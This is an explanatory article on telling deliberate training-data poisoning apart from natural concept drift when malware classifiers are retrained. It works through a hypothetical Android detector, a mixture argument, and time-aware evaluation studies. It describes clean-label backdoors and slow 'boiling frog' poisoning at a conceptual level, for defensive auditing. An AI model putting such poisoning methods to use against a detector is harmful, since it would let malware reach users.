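# Telling Training-Set Poisoning from Concept Drift in Retrained Malware Detectors

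## What happens when a malware detector is retrained, and what can go wrong?

A malware detector classifies a file as malicious software (malware) or an ordinary, benign program. Older detectors looked for signatures, short byte sequences that analysts had picked out of known malware. Many current detectors use machine learning. An algorithm fits a classifier to a large collection of files already labeled malware or benign, and the classifier can then label new files. Many of these classifiers rely on static analysis, which means they examine a file's contents without running it.

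A malware classifier goes out of date because attackers keep writing new malware and ordinary software changes too. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's statement that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025. The paper also reports that the F1 score of a fixed static classifier fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year on BODMAS, a public collection of Windows files mostly from 2019 and 2020. (F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right; 1 is perfect.) The decline looks steeper on Android. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), the F1 score of a classifier trained on one year of apps dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of newer apps.

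The usual remedy, retraining on fresh files, works reasonably well. Monthly updates on BODMAS cut the average share of missed malware from 6.4% to 4.2%. But some of the fresh files come from strangers, and a malware author can plant files among them to make the next version miss certain malware. Engineers who find an odd change between two versions therefore have to consider both whether software changed and whether somebody planted files.

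### From version 7 to version 8

A hypothetical vendor has an Android malware detector, currently at version 7. In each monthly retraining cycle, the vendor collects new files, labels them, trains a new version and releases it. The next release will be version 8.

Malware-detection vendors get files from their customers' machines, exchange agreements with other security companies, and commercial feeds, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025). They also use sharing platforms where anyone, including an attacker, can upload a file, as *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) points out. They accept this risk because they need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, by that paper's estimate. Benign software is hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of the same product,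 and the output of different compilers. Inspecting so many files one by one is hardly feasible.

Learning algorithms take numbers as input, so the vendor next turns each file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list with one position per property. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) did this for Android apps with yes/no properties. The system reads an app's manifest (the file that lists what the app needs) and its code, and collects strings for requested permissions, hardware, component names, calls to sensitive system functions, and network addresses. The data contained about 545,000 different strings. An app's vector has a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 for every other string, so it is nearly all zeros.

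Here are five positions of such a vector for an app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The first four come from an example by Arp and colleagues. The fifth, PayService, is a component of a payment library that any developer can build into an app. PayService and the weights are invented.

| Feature | Value for this app | Weight in version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: telephony | 1 | 0.3 |
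| Hardware: Wi-Fi | 0 | 0.1 |
| Permission: SEND_SMS | 1 | 0.6 |
| Permission: DELETE_PACKAGES | 0 | 0.5 |
| Component: PayService | 1 | 0.4 |

Drebin's classifier is linear. Training gives each feature s a weight w_s, and the score of an app x is the sum of the weights of the features it contains, f(x) = Σ w_s. The classifier labels the app malware if f(x) exceeds a threshold t. With t = 1.0, version 7 scores the app at 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.3 and flags it.

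Windows detectors more often use measured quantities. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, list the raw features of one Windows program: a size of 33,334 bytes, 41 imported functions, 170 text strings with an average length of about 8.2 characters, and a code section with an entropy of 6.37. Entropy measures how evenly the byte values are spread, and compressed or encrypted code comes close to the maximum of 8. Because there is no limit to the number of possible function names, EMBER hashes each imported function's name to one of 1,024 positions, and different names can land on the same one. The current version of this format, introduced by Joyce and colleagues, has 2,568 numbers per file. In either style, a given version of a detector gives the same verdict to two files with the same vector, however much they differ in ways that the features leave out.

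The files then need labels, which come largely from other antivirus products. VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, runs each uploaded file through about 70 of them. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first upload, and as malicious if five or more products without known business ties to each other did. They discarded everything in between. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) required four products to flag an Android app before counting it as malware, and about 9% of the apps in their source collection were flagged by only one to three. Anderson and Roth had required more than 40, and acknowledged that this made their dataset relatively easy. A strict rule makes labels more reliable by discarding the files on which products disagree, but those are probably the files a detector most needs to learn from.

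Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that were later labeled malicious. A vendor that labels files on the day they arrive would train on such files as benign, even without an attacker. Verdicts that change afterwards are an ordinary source of difference between versions of the detector.

Human analysts give better labels, but Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, estimate that one analyst handles only about 80 files a day. Active learning is the standard way to make good use of that time. The classifier scores the new files, a selection rule picks a small number on which the classifier is least certain, analysts label those, and the vendor adds them to the training data and retrains. Chen and colleagues labelled 200 apps a month this way, about two and a half days of work for one analyst. Their classifier missed an average of 9% of malware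 over seven years, compared with 14% for the best earlier selection method and 38% for a classifier that was never updated.

Some researchers have tried to retrain detectors without an analyst. DroidEvolver, an Android detector, used its own verdicts on new apps as training labels. According to Chen and colleagues, later work found that it quickly poisoned itself. The damage resembled that of a poisoning attack, though nobody had planted anything in the training data.

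Each month, engineers can train the detector from scratch or continue training the previous version, which is called a warm start. Chen and colleagues got better results with a warm start, and suspect that otherwise the many old files outweigh the few new ones. If they are right, a warm start also gives last month's files more influence on version 8, wherever those files came from.

Before release, the vendor tests version 8 on labelled files that it kept out of training, preferably the most recent ones. Joyce and colleagues, for example, used 52 weeks of data for training and the following 12 for testing. If the scores have not dropped, the vendor releases the new version. With Drebin, the phone receives only the list of weights.

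### Concept drift

The files a detector meets at a given time follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each combination of feature vector x and label y. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines concept drift as a difference in this distribution between a start time and an end time. Because P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x), drift can come from a change in the mix of files, P(x), or in the relationship between features and label, P(y|x). A shift in the overall share of malware, P(y), can affect both.

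In *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues give malware examples of three kinds of shift. P(x) changes when certain system calls become more or less frequent in apps. P(y) changes when malware becomes more prevalent. P(y|x) changes when a new family appears whose files have the same values as benign apps for the chosen features. A feature vector that used to belong to benign apps now often belongs to malware, so the classifier makes errors on it even though nothing else has changed.

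These three are connected. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, apply Bayes' theorem, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x). Suppose that 5% of malware and 0.5% of benign apps have a given vector. If 10% of all apps are malware, an app with that vector is malware with probability 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0045), about 53%. If the share of malware falls to 5% and nothing else changes, the probability falls to about 34%, and the best verdict on the vector changes from malware to benign. The share of malware among Android apps is uncertain, and Kan and colleagues collect estimates from 6% to 16.3%.

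Barbero and colleagues concede that in practice it can be extremely hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each kind of change, and security researchers tend to call all such changes concept drift. A change in P(x) is visible in new files as soon as they arrive, but a change in P(y|x) usually shows up only once the files have labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that true labels in this field come with significant delay.

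Drift also differs in pace. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) defines drift as sudden when one distribution replaces another at a single point in time, gradual when the replacement is progressive, and recurring when an earlier distribution returns after an interval. All three are plausible in malware. Singh and colleagues expect a family to change slowly while its developers add functions and fix bugs, with an occasional jump when they rewrite the code or switch compilers. Amalapuram and colleagues stress that old families and feature patterns also reappear. Sudden drift is the easiest to detect, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026).

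Natural drift, meaning drift that doesn't come from an attack on the training data, can also be surprisingly small. Singh and colleagues followed more than 3,500 files from three Windows malware families over five years, after removing packing, the compression or encryption that hides a file's code. The variants' similarity to an early one stayed about the same over time, and retraining a classifier barely improved its accuracy. Three families is a small sample, and they warn against generalising. Joyce and colleagues found something similar over a shorter period, with a classifier that separated malware from benign files very well across the 12 weeks after training. It did worse on families absent from training, where the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.90, against more than 0.99 on the whole test set. Part of that gap comes from the different proportions of malware, which made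 up under 1% of the files in the test on new families and half of the files in the whole test set.

### Poisoning

Poisoning means deliberately placing files in the training data to change what the trained model does. Poisoning attacks are classified both by how the files get in and by what they do to the model, so one attack can belong to several types.

The crudest attack, which researchers call an availability attack, aims to make the model worse overall. The attacker needs many bad or misleading files, which enter the training set when the vendor collects files or when somebody labels them. Ordinary testing before release is most likely to reveal this kind of attack.

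Severi and colleagues assumed that attackers cannot control the labels in training data, because several independent antivirus engines vote on them, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) calls such control almost impossible. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) casts doubt on that by describing a scenario in which wrong labels reach training sets through the antivirus labelling services themselves, while overall scores on clean test files hold up.

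In clean-label poisoning, every planted file has a correct label. The files are typically harmless programs, correctly labeled benign by the antivirus vote, and the attacker manipulates only which features they contain. They enter the training set at the collection step, and rechecking their labels finds no errors.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a file contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Severi and colleagues state the attacker's ideal formally. Let F be the classifier that clean data would have produced, F_b the backdoored one, X a set of files without the trigger, and X_b files with the trigger, whose true label is y. In the ideal case, F_b(X) = F(X), F(X_b) = y, and F_b(X_b) = y_b ≠ y. In malware detection, y_b is always benign. The first equation makes the backdoor hard for the vendor to catch in testing before release, because a perfect backdoor changes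 no verdicts on files without the trigger. Clean-label backdoor files also enter the training data at collection. Severi and colleagues think the training step is mostly out of an attacker's reach, since security companies train in-house or at least keep control of the software.

### Version 8 misses what version 7 caught

Version 8 scores as well as version 7 on its test, and the vendor releases it. Two weeks later an auditor runs both versions over the same recent apps and finds 60 negative flips, which are files that version 7 flagged and version 8 lets through. All 60 are premium-SMS malware from one family, and all contain PayService. The weights of Telephony and SEND_SMS haven't changed, but the weight of PayService has fallen from 0.4 to −0.1, so the app in the table now scores 0.8, below the threshold.

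This change can happen without an attack. Until last month, the vendor had seen the payment library mostly in malware. Then some legitimate shops adopted it, and the vendor received 500 of their apps, correctly labeled benign. The retrained detector reasonably no longer treats PayService as a sign of malware. This is natural drift in benign software, and it changes P(y|x).

In the other history, the malware's developers uploaded 500 harmless apps with the same library to a sharing platform, and the antivirus vote correctly labeled them benign. PayService is then the trigger of a clean-label backdoor, which was meant to get the 60 missed apps past the detector.

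Either poisoning or drift could explain why the missed files belong to one family. The survey of attacks on Windows detectors notes that poisoning against a whole family is easier to detect if the defender checks each family separately, and such a check would certainly have flagged this family. But files in the same family share code, so a natural change in how the model treats one component will also affect a single family most. For example, Arp and colleagues mention that several variants of the Android family DroidKungFu use the same service names.

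The auditor must also rule out more ordinary causes. Amalapuram and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from new files damages what a model learned from old ones. This alone can make a new version miss malware that its predecessor caught. Here the fall in a single weight makes forgetting less likely, but most detectors are not linear and have no such list of weights to check. A drift detector, which scores how much new files differ from the training data, cannot settle the question either. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) warns that poisoning can act on the same term that natural drift changes, P(y|x), and may lead such a detector to adapt to a change that is not natural. In the example, the poisoned and natural histories can add the same 500 vectors with the same labels, so the same training procedure returns the same weights.

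## Can poisoning and natural change be told apart from the data alone?

Suppose the auditor of version 8 receives everything the vendor has stored: each file in the new batch, its label, both versions of the detector and their training code. Few auditors get that much, and even these records can't prove that somebody planted the 500 payment apps. This follows from a short argument about mixtures, which needs no experiment but has one disputable premise.

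### The mixture argument

1. The incoming files and their labels follow a distribution P = (1 − e)N + eQ. N is the distribution of natural files, Q is the distribution of planted files, and e is the planted share, which is zero if nobody attacked.
2. The auditor sees only draws from P. With an unlimited supply of files the auditor could work out P exactly, but no file carries a mark that assigns it to N or to Q.
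3. Nothing limits what N may be. Software can change in any way at all from one month to the next.

If all three hold, an attack produces the same data as no attack (e = 0) with P itself as the natural distribution. Any statistic an auditor could compute from the files and labels behaves identically in both cases, so it cannot change the odds the auditor gave to an attack beforehand. The same is true of smaller attacks. For any share e′ from 0 to e, the natural distribution N′ = [(1 − e)N + (e − e′)Q] / (1 − e′), mixed with a share e′ of Q, also gives P. For example, the same batch of 10,000 apps could contain 500 planted apps, 200 planted apps plus 300 from real shops, or no planted apps at all.

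Older batches don't help, because they show only what the natural distribution N used to be, and N could be anything today unless there is a limit on drift. The trained detector doesn't help either, because the vendor's code computed it from the same files. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) make this last point formally in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They show that any method that finds backdoors from a model's parameters alone can be turned into one that works at least as well for somebody who holds the training files.

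The argument shows that a verdict of poisoning always rests on knowledge of how software changes, which has to come from somewhere other than the batch. People who work with malware have a lot of this knowledge and are right to use it, so nobody believes the third premise as it stands.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) describe a closely related problem in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. They start from a known "nominal" distribution P₀ and a second sample drawn from P_X = (1 − π)P₀ + πP₁, where P₁ is an unknown distribution of novelties. They point out that even perfect knowledge of P₀ and P_X does not determine π. A share γ of the nominal data can be counted as novelties instead, and (1 − π − γ)P₀ + (π + γ)P₁′ still equals P_X, up to the extreme case in which every observation is a novelty. The malware auditor is worse off, because N is unknown as well as Q. Data can therefore also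 be reassigned from Q to N, until no planted files remain.

Blanchard and colleagues make π unique by assuming that P₁ is a "proper novelty distribution", meaning it is not itself a mixture that includes P₀. Under this assumption, π is the smallest share of novelties that explains the difference between the two samples. Scott (2019) gives an example from radiation detection in *Mixture Proportion Estimation*. No source emits only neutrons, so every neutron sample also contains gamma rays. One can estimate the gamma-ray share only if the pure neutron signals don't themselves include a portion distributed like gamma rays.

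In the example, the method gives a lower bound that could reflect poisoning, drift or both. Take last month's labelled files as nominal and choose any rule f that picks out suspicious files. Then π ≥ 1 − R_X / (1 − R₀), where R₀ is the fraction of last month's files that f picks out and R_X is the fraction of the new files that it doesn't. Suppose f picks out apps with PayService and a benign label, and these made up 0.1% of last month's files and 5.1% of this month's. Then π ≥ 1 − 0.949/0.999, or about 5%, ignoring sampling error, so last month's mix doesn't account for at least about 5% of the batch. But apps from real shops raise this figure just as an attacker's files do. It is a lower bound on the planted share only if there has been no drift, so that last month's distribution is still the natural one.

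A low figure for π would not show that the batch is clean either. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, outside finite spaces, no useful upper limit on π holds for all distributions, because novelties can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from nominal data.

Even without drift, knowing the natural distribution exactly does not guarantee that a detector can find poisoning. Pichler and colleagues show that if files can take infinitely many forms, then for every detector with this knowledge there is some clean distribution and some backdoor against which it does no better than a coin toss. Detection is possible in theory when files are represented by a finite number of yes/no features. But with only 100 such features plus the label, an error rate of at most 10%, and a planted distribution at least halfway between full overlap with the natural one and no overlap, their bound requires more than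 10¹⁵ training files. This is a worst case over all possible attacks, and they stress that detection can work in specific scenarios. A detector that looks for one particular kind of trigger assumes something about the planted distribution, and that assumption can be enough to make detection possible.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show the same difficulty with photographs in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large public image collection, without changing the labels. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. An honest collection could easily contain correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats. They also describe triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes a model trained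 on another standard image set towards "deer". In the malware example, PayService would also be a trigger that nobody planted if real shops adopted it.

### What could break the tie

One option is to assume limits on how natural data behave. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) prove that effective poisoning is always statistically detectable if the clean data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves the probability of the whole sequence unchanged. That assumption may be reasonable for the image collections in their experiments. It fails for software that drifts over time, because files from January and files from December are not interchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to monthly retraining and doesn't contradict the argument above.

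The speed of a change is a weaker clue to its cause. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and its partner agencies treat poisoned data and data drift as separate risks in their guidance on AI data. According to the trade outlet CPO Magazine, the guidance advises operators that drift appears as a slow loss of accuracy and poisoning as sharp spikes of problems. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle*, an article on a security vendor's site, reports the guidance more cautiously, stating that gradual shifts typically indicate drift and abrupt ones can signal poisoning. That caution is warranted because natural change in malware is sometimes abrupt too. Speed is a reasonable guide to what to look at first, but it can't establish whether the cause is poisoning or drift.

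Defences against backdoors in other fields also depend on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each can fail. Some defences assume that planted examples sit apart from the rest in the network's embedding, the list of numbers it computes for each input, but an attacker who knows this can plant examples that do not. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that planted examples contribute nothing to accuracy on clean data, and a clean-label attack can get around the second assumption. Certified defences guarantee that no attack below a given size succeeds, but only if every natural feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can plant. That assumption seems especially doubtful for malware, where a new family may have only a handful of known files.

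Knowing who sent each file adds information that the mixture argument leaves out. If PayService also becomes more common in files from customers' own machines, and the attacker has no access to those machines, then real adoption becomes the more likely explanation. This assumes that trusted and untrusted sources follow the same natural trends, and that the vendor knows which sources to trust. Esfandiari and colleagues note that standard data-security practice doesn't cover insiders, or attackers who spoof credentials or trustworthy names. An honest exchange partner may also pass on files from a public platform, so the sender of a file often didn't make it.

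Verified labels rule out attacks that need wrong labels. This separates poisoning from natural change only if the poisoning worked through the labels, and in the payment example every label is correct whether the cause was poisoning or natural change.

The vendor can learn more by changing the training set. In counterfactual retraining, it trains again without the 500 apps and checks whether the weight of PayService returns to 0.4. If it does, those apps caused the change, assuming that the auditor removed the right files and that repeated training runs don't differ much. Khaddaj and colleagues ran a far larger version of this experiment. They planted a red square in 1% of the pictures in an image set, changed those pictures' labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the resulting set. They then measured across these models how much one more training picture with the square changed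 a model's output on other pictures with it. They call this the strength of a feature.

Their defence then assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one instead. This is a good argument if the aim is to remove dangerous features, but it doesn't help determine where a feature came from. Removing the 500 apps restores the old weight whether shops or criminals made them.

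The last kind of evidence is use of the trigger. If malware starts to carry a pattern shortly after a new version of the detector has learned to treat it as a sign of harmless software, and the malware had no other reason to carry it, someone probably planned this. PayService is a poor example because premium-SMS malware might well have a use for payment code. A meaningless string that appears in harmless uploads in May and in malware in June would be much stronger evidence. Even then, a criminal may have found a blind spot that arose naturally. This evidence also arrives only after some malware has got through.

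### Four hard cases

Poisoning is most often hard to tell from natural drift when malware authors adapt to the current detector. Saul and colleagues cite research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results, and change the code until nothing flags it. Experts later correctly label some of these files as malware, and vendors train on them. This is natural drift as long as the author is targeting the current detector. But uploading a file to a public scanner also puts it where vendors collect training data, so the same upload can be a test, an attempt at poisoning, or both, depending only on the author's purpose.

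Malware may harm the next version of a detector even if its author never thought about training. Malware built to look ordinary adds ordinary features to the training set under a malware label, and the retrained detector might then raise false alarms on harmless programs. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines evasion and poisoning together, against a drift detector combined with a classifier.

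The second case involves no attacker. Software companies sometimes use commercial packers to protect their programs from copying. Suppose a detector's training data contain 1,000 files packed with one such product, 900 of them malware. The packer then becomes popular, and 2,000 harmless packed programs are added within a month. The share of malware among these files drops from 90% to 30%, and the retrained detector becomes less likely to flag files that use the packer, including malware. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* cites a division of malware drift into new families and packed or evolved old ones. This case fits neither category, because the malware hasn't changed.

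A rule that treats abrupt change as suspicious would raise a false alarm here. An attacker who packed 2,000 harmless programs with the same product would cause the same shift in the weights. The two cases differ in evidence outside the files. Real software companies announce releases, sign their installers and have customers whose machines send copies to the detector's vendor.

Wrong antivirus labels can harm a detector without any poisoning or drift. If one antivirus company ships a faulty signature that flags a popular installer, and several other products copy the verdict, the vendors' vote labels thousands of harmless installers as malware. The next version of the detector learns the mistake, although nobody planted anything and the installers haven't changed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes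 label noise from an attack on the grounds that noise has no malicious intent and no underlying pattern. Copied antivirus errors have no malicious intent, but they do have a pattern, since they all mislabel the same product as malware. Analysts can find and correct the errors by verifying the labels of a sample, but they still wouldn't learn whether somebody had provoked the faulty signature on purpose.

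Poisoning is hardest to tell from natural change when the attacker copies a real trend. Suppose real shops contribute 40 new PayService apps a month and an attacker adds ten more that closely resemble them. Q is then almost part of N, which the condition of proper novelty excludes. Pichler and colleagues have to assume that the clean and planted distributions differ before they can state their problem, because detection is clearly impossible if they are identical.

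Limiting how much weights can change per release slows this attack but doesn't expose it. Suppose the vendor refuses any release in which a weight moves by more than 0.05. An attacker then needs six monthly releases to bring PayService from 0.4 to 0.1, at which point the app from the earlier table scores exactly 1.0 and is no longer above the threshold. Singh and colleagues call this kind of attack "boiling frog". They found that some malware families barely drift, and noted that a detector for such families may stay reliable for long periods provided nobody poisons it this way. However, the attack achieves less the closer it keeps to the real trend. For example, adding ten apps to 40 mostly hastens a change the detector would have undergone anyway.

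### Intent and effect

These cases are hard mainly because poisoning is deliberate by definition, and no measurement of files, labels or weights can show whether somebody placed files in the training data in order to change the model. Khaddaj and colleagues remark that their tennis ball, which has the effect of a backdoor, would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions, although nobody had altered the training data.

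An auditor can mostly determine from the vendor's own records whether the new version does worse on some files and which training files are responsible. Analysts confirm that the 60 missed apps are malware, and the auditor retrains the detector without the suspect batch. The result does not depend on who made the batch.

Part of the effect still depends on N. The lower weight for PayService makes version 8 miss 60 malicious files, but it may also prevent false alarms. If the shops are real, their customers run these apps, and a vendor who deletes the 500 files from training will start to flag legitimate software again. If an attacker made all 500, hardly anybody runs them, and deleting them does no harm. The auditor can therefore attribute the missed malware to those files, but cannot tell from the batch whether the change did more harm than good. Later data help more than a closer look at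 the old batch would, because real shops keep producing apps that turn up on customers' phones, and an attacker would have to fake that as well.

Intent still matters for what the vendor does next. A vendor who believes there was an attack will block the account, review its other uploads, and expect a second attempt from a different account. The evidence comes from upload logs, account histories and the timing of the malware. If one account uploaded five hundred shop apps and had been opened a week before the malware appeared, most people would be suspicious, even though there might be nothing wrong with the apps themselves.

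## How much change between versions is normal?

The auditor can't tell much from the fall in one weight and the 60 missed files without knowing how much successive versions of the detector differ when nobody attacks it. Every retraining changes some verdicts. To find out how many is usual, the auditor has to test old versions on the files they would have met in use. Malware researchers have often tested detectors on unrealistic sets of files instead. They reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android detectors, but those scores depended heavily on how they had chosen the test files.

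### Time-aware evaluation

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in the original *TESSERACT* paper and set three constraints for a realistic test. Kan and colleagues later extended the work.

1. Every training file must be older than every test file. Many studies had used cross-validation, which splits the files at random into parts and tests on each part after training on the rest. The detector then trains on variants of nearly every family in the test, including families that would have been new to a detector in use.
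2. In each test period, the benign and malicious files must come from the same dates. If the malware is older than the benign apps, a classifier can score well by recognising Android functions that didn't exist when the malware was written.
3. The test files must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third constraint matters because F1 depends on the mix of malicious and benign apps. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of benign apps. Among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it catches 80, misses 20 and wrongly flags 18, so F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 18), or 0.81. If 900 of the 1,000 apps are malicious, the same detector gets 0.89. Smaller shifts in the mix also make versions harder to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues let the monthly share of malware vary between 8% and 12%, and over that range the same detector's F1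 would move between 0.79 and 0.82.

Their summary measure is the area under time (AUT). Divide the test period into N slots, usually months, and let f(x_k) be the detector's score in slot k. Then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the line that joins the monthly scores, and a detector that never errs gets 1. If a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in four successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65, so its AUT is 2.20 / 3, about 0.73. A detector with the same scores in reverse order also gets 0.73, although it ends the period at 0.9 instead of 0.7. AUT is therefore useful for comparing two detectors over a period, but an auditor who wants to know when something changed needs the monthly scores, or AUT over short windows.

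The constraints lowered scores a great deal. On about 130,000 apps from 2014 to 2016, Drebin's F1 was 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.58 when Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on the 2014 apps and tested it on those from the next two years. MaMaDroid, a detector that models which system functions call which, fell from 0.83 to 0.32, and it had scored 0.97 in cross-validation with 90% malware. Breaking a constraint can mislead an auditor by either raising or lowering the score. Mismatched dates for benign and malicious apps raised Drebin's score to 0.77 on these data, but on the larger collection that Kan and colleagues assembled for 2014 to 2018, the mismatch gave 0.30, compared with 0.47 in the realistic test.

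The apps are about a decade old, but the quarterly figures from the larger collection still show how unsteady natural change can be. Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014, never updated it, and computed AUT for each quarter from 2015 to 2018. The score started at 0.75. It typically moved by about 0.04 between neighbouring quarters, but seven of the fifteen moves were 0.10 or more, and two of those seven were increases. The last move was a fall from 0.55 to 0.14. An earlier fall, from 0.57 to 0.41 in the last quarter of 2016, may partly reflect how the data were gathered rather than a change in the malware, because the repository they sampled had collected fewer apps that quarter.

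The performance of a detector that is never updated shows how fast the files change, and a retrained detector's performance should vary less. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new files, its AUT over two years rose from 0.58 to 0.82. Labelling only the 1% of new apps it was least certain about, 709 apps, raised it to 0.71. The auditor has to compare version 8 with other retrained versions, because almost any update would look stable next to a frozen detector.

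### Longer histories

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four kinds of classifier on the first two years and tested them on the later ones. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.97 on files held out from the training period, 0.59 on 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on 2018 to 2025. In that last period it missed 64% of malware, while its false alarms had fallen from 2.7% to 1.3% of benign apps. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, which breaks the third *TESSERACT* constraint, so the F1 scores are probably higher than they would be at a realistic share of malware.

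Scores in LAMDA dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017 and again between 2023 and 2024, but they were better in 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. By contrast, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) describes the loss as growing steadily with the number of years between training and testing. That study used seven kinds of classifier and Android apps from 2008 to 2020, and compared training on a single year with retraining on every year up to a given date. Retraining narrowed the gap between scores on later files and scores on files from the training year but never closed it, and the classifiers differed more from one another as the gap grew. In both studies detectors got worse with time, but LAMDA's better years suggest that the number of years is only a rough guide to how much worse.

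Joyce and colleagues' larger collection of 3.2 million files in six formats covers little more than a year, and their classifier held up well over the twelve weeks they tested. A drop of 0.1 in one quarter, which was common for the frozen Drebin, would be very unusual for that classifier. So an auditor can't apply a threshold for normal change from a published study to a different detector.

The features that matter most to a model can also change a lot from month to month. For each month of LAMDA, Haque and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a model's output among its input features, to list the 100 most important features. They compared neighbouring months using the Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of all the features on two lists that appear on only one of them. The distance was close to 0.9 throughout, so neighbouring lists shared only about 18 features. The lists were much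 more stable on an older Android collection. Each month's list rested on only 100 test files, so some of the turnover is probably sampling noise. Even so, a feature that suddenly becomes important or unimportant is weak evidence of an attack if most of the list changes every month.

### Old features and new families

Android apps keep acquiring new components and addresses, which might be what makes a detector go out of date. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is It Overkill?* on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. Each month they retrained two versions of a neural network on the latest three months of apps and tested them on the next month's. For one version, they selected 20,000 features afresh at each retraining. For the other, they kept the 20,000 selected from the first three months of 2015, so it could learn new weights but not use any feature that appeared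 later.

The two detectors did almost equally well for seven years, and the one with the old features was slightly ahead in the later years. This was true even though the number of distinct features in the apps grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any app at the end. The result held with half or a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, with two other kinds of classifier, and on Windows files from 2017 and 2018. A detector that was never retrained did get worse, which the authors attribute mainly to data-space drift, a shift in how common existing features are among benign and malicious files. Feature-space drift, the arrival of features the detector has never used, had little or no effect.

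By this measure, the change in PayService is ordinary, because the feature was already there and only its relationship to the label changed. The result also suggests that a vendor can fix the feature set for a year or two with little loss of accuracy, and can then compare weights position by position across versions. However, adding new features did help when Chen, Zhang and colleagues updated DroidEvolver with its own verdicts, which were often wrong.

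Data-space drift is a broad category, so an auditor would also want to know which files are behind it. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, developed a method for tracing lost performance to malware families. They used Android apps from 2014 to 2018, keeping only the five largest of 177 malware families, and trained a linear classifier with Drebin's features on the first six months. For each later month, they split the files in half, added one half to the original training data, and trained a second classifier, which they call an oracle because it has seen files from that month. They then tested both classifiers on the other half. The difference in F1 scores shows how much training on that month's files helped, and the malware that only the oracle caught shows which families account for the first classifier's lost performance.

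The difference grew most sharply in months 25, 31 and 52 of the test period. Almost all the extra malware the oracle caught belonged to the Airpush family in month 25, and to the Airpush and Dnotua families in the other two months. An oracle trained on the month's malware but not its benign apps did about as well as the full one, so changes in benign software contributed little. Adding six months of Dnotua files to the original training set raised later scores considerably, though some drops remained, which is good evidence that Dnotua caused much of the loss but not all of it.

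Among the Dnotua files that the first classifier missed, the weight of the address googletagmanager.com rose from 0.7 in that classifier to 41.7 in the oracle. Google Tag Manager is a legitimate service for tracking and advertising, and its address occurs in 39% of the benign apps and 89% of the Dnotua files. One new family multiplied the weight of a common component by about 60, presumably without any attack. An auditor who saw only the two lists of weights would probably have found this more alarming than the change in PayService.

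Dnotua lowered the detector's performance because it was a new family, and Airpush did so because its files changed over time. To separate these two effects, Chow and colleagues trained a classifier on benign apps and a single family's files from its first six months, then tested it on that family's later files. The classifier caught 100% of later Revmob files, 99% of Dnotua, 84% of Dowgin, 51% of Airpush and 37% of Kuguo. A classifier trained on Dowgin alone caught 94% of Kuguo, far more than one trained on early Kuguo, so a training batch can change how well a detector recognises a family that isn't in the batch.

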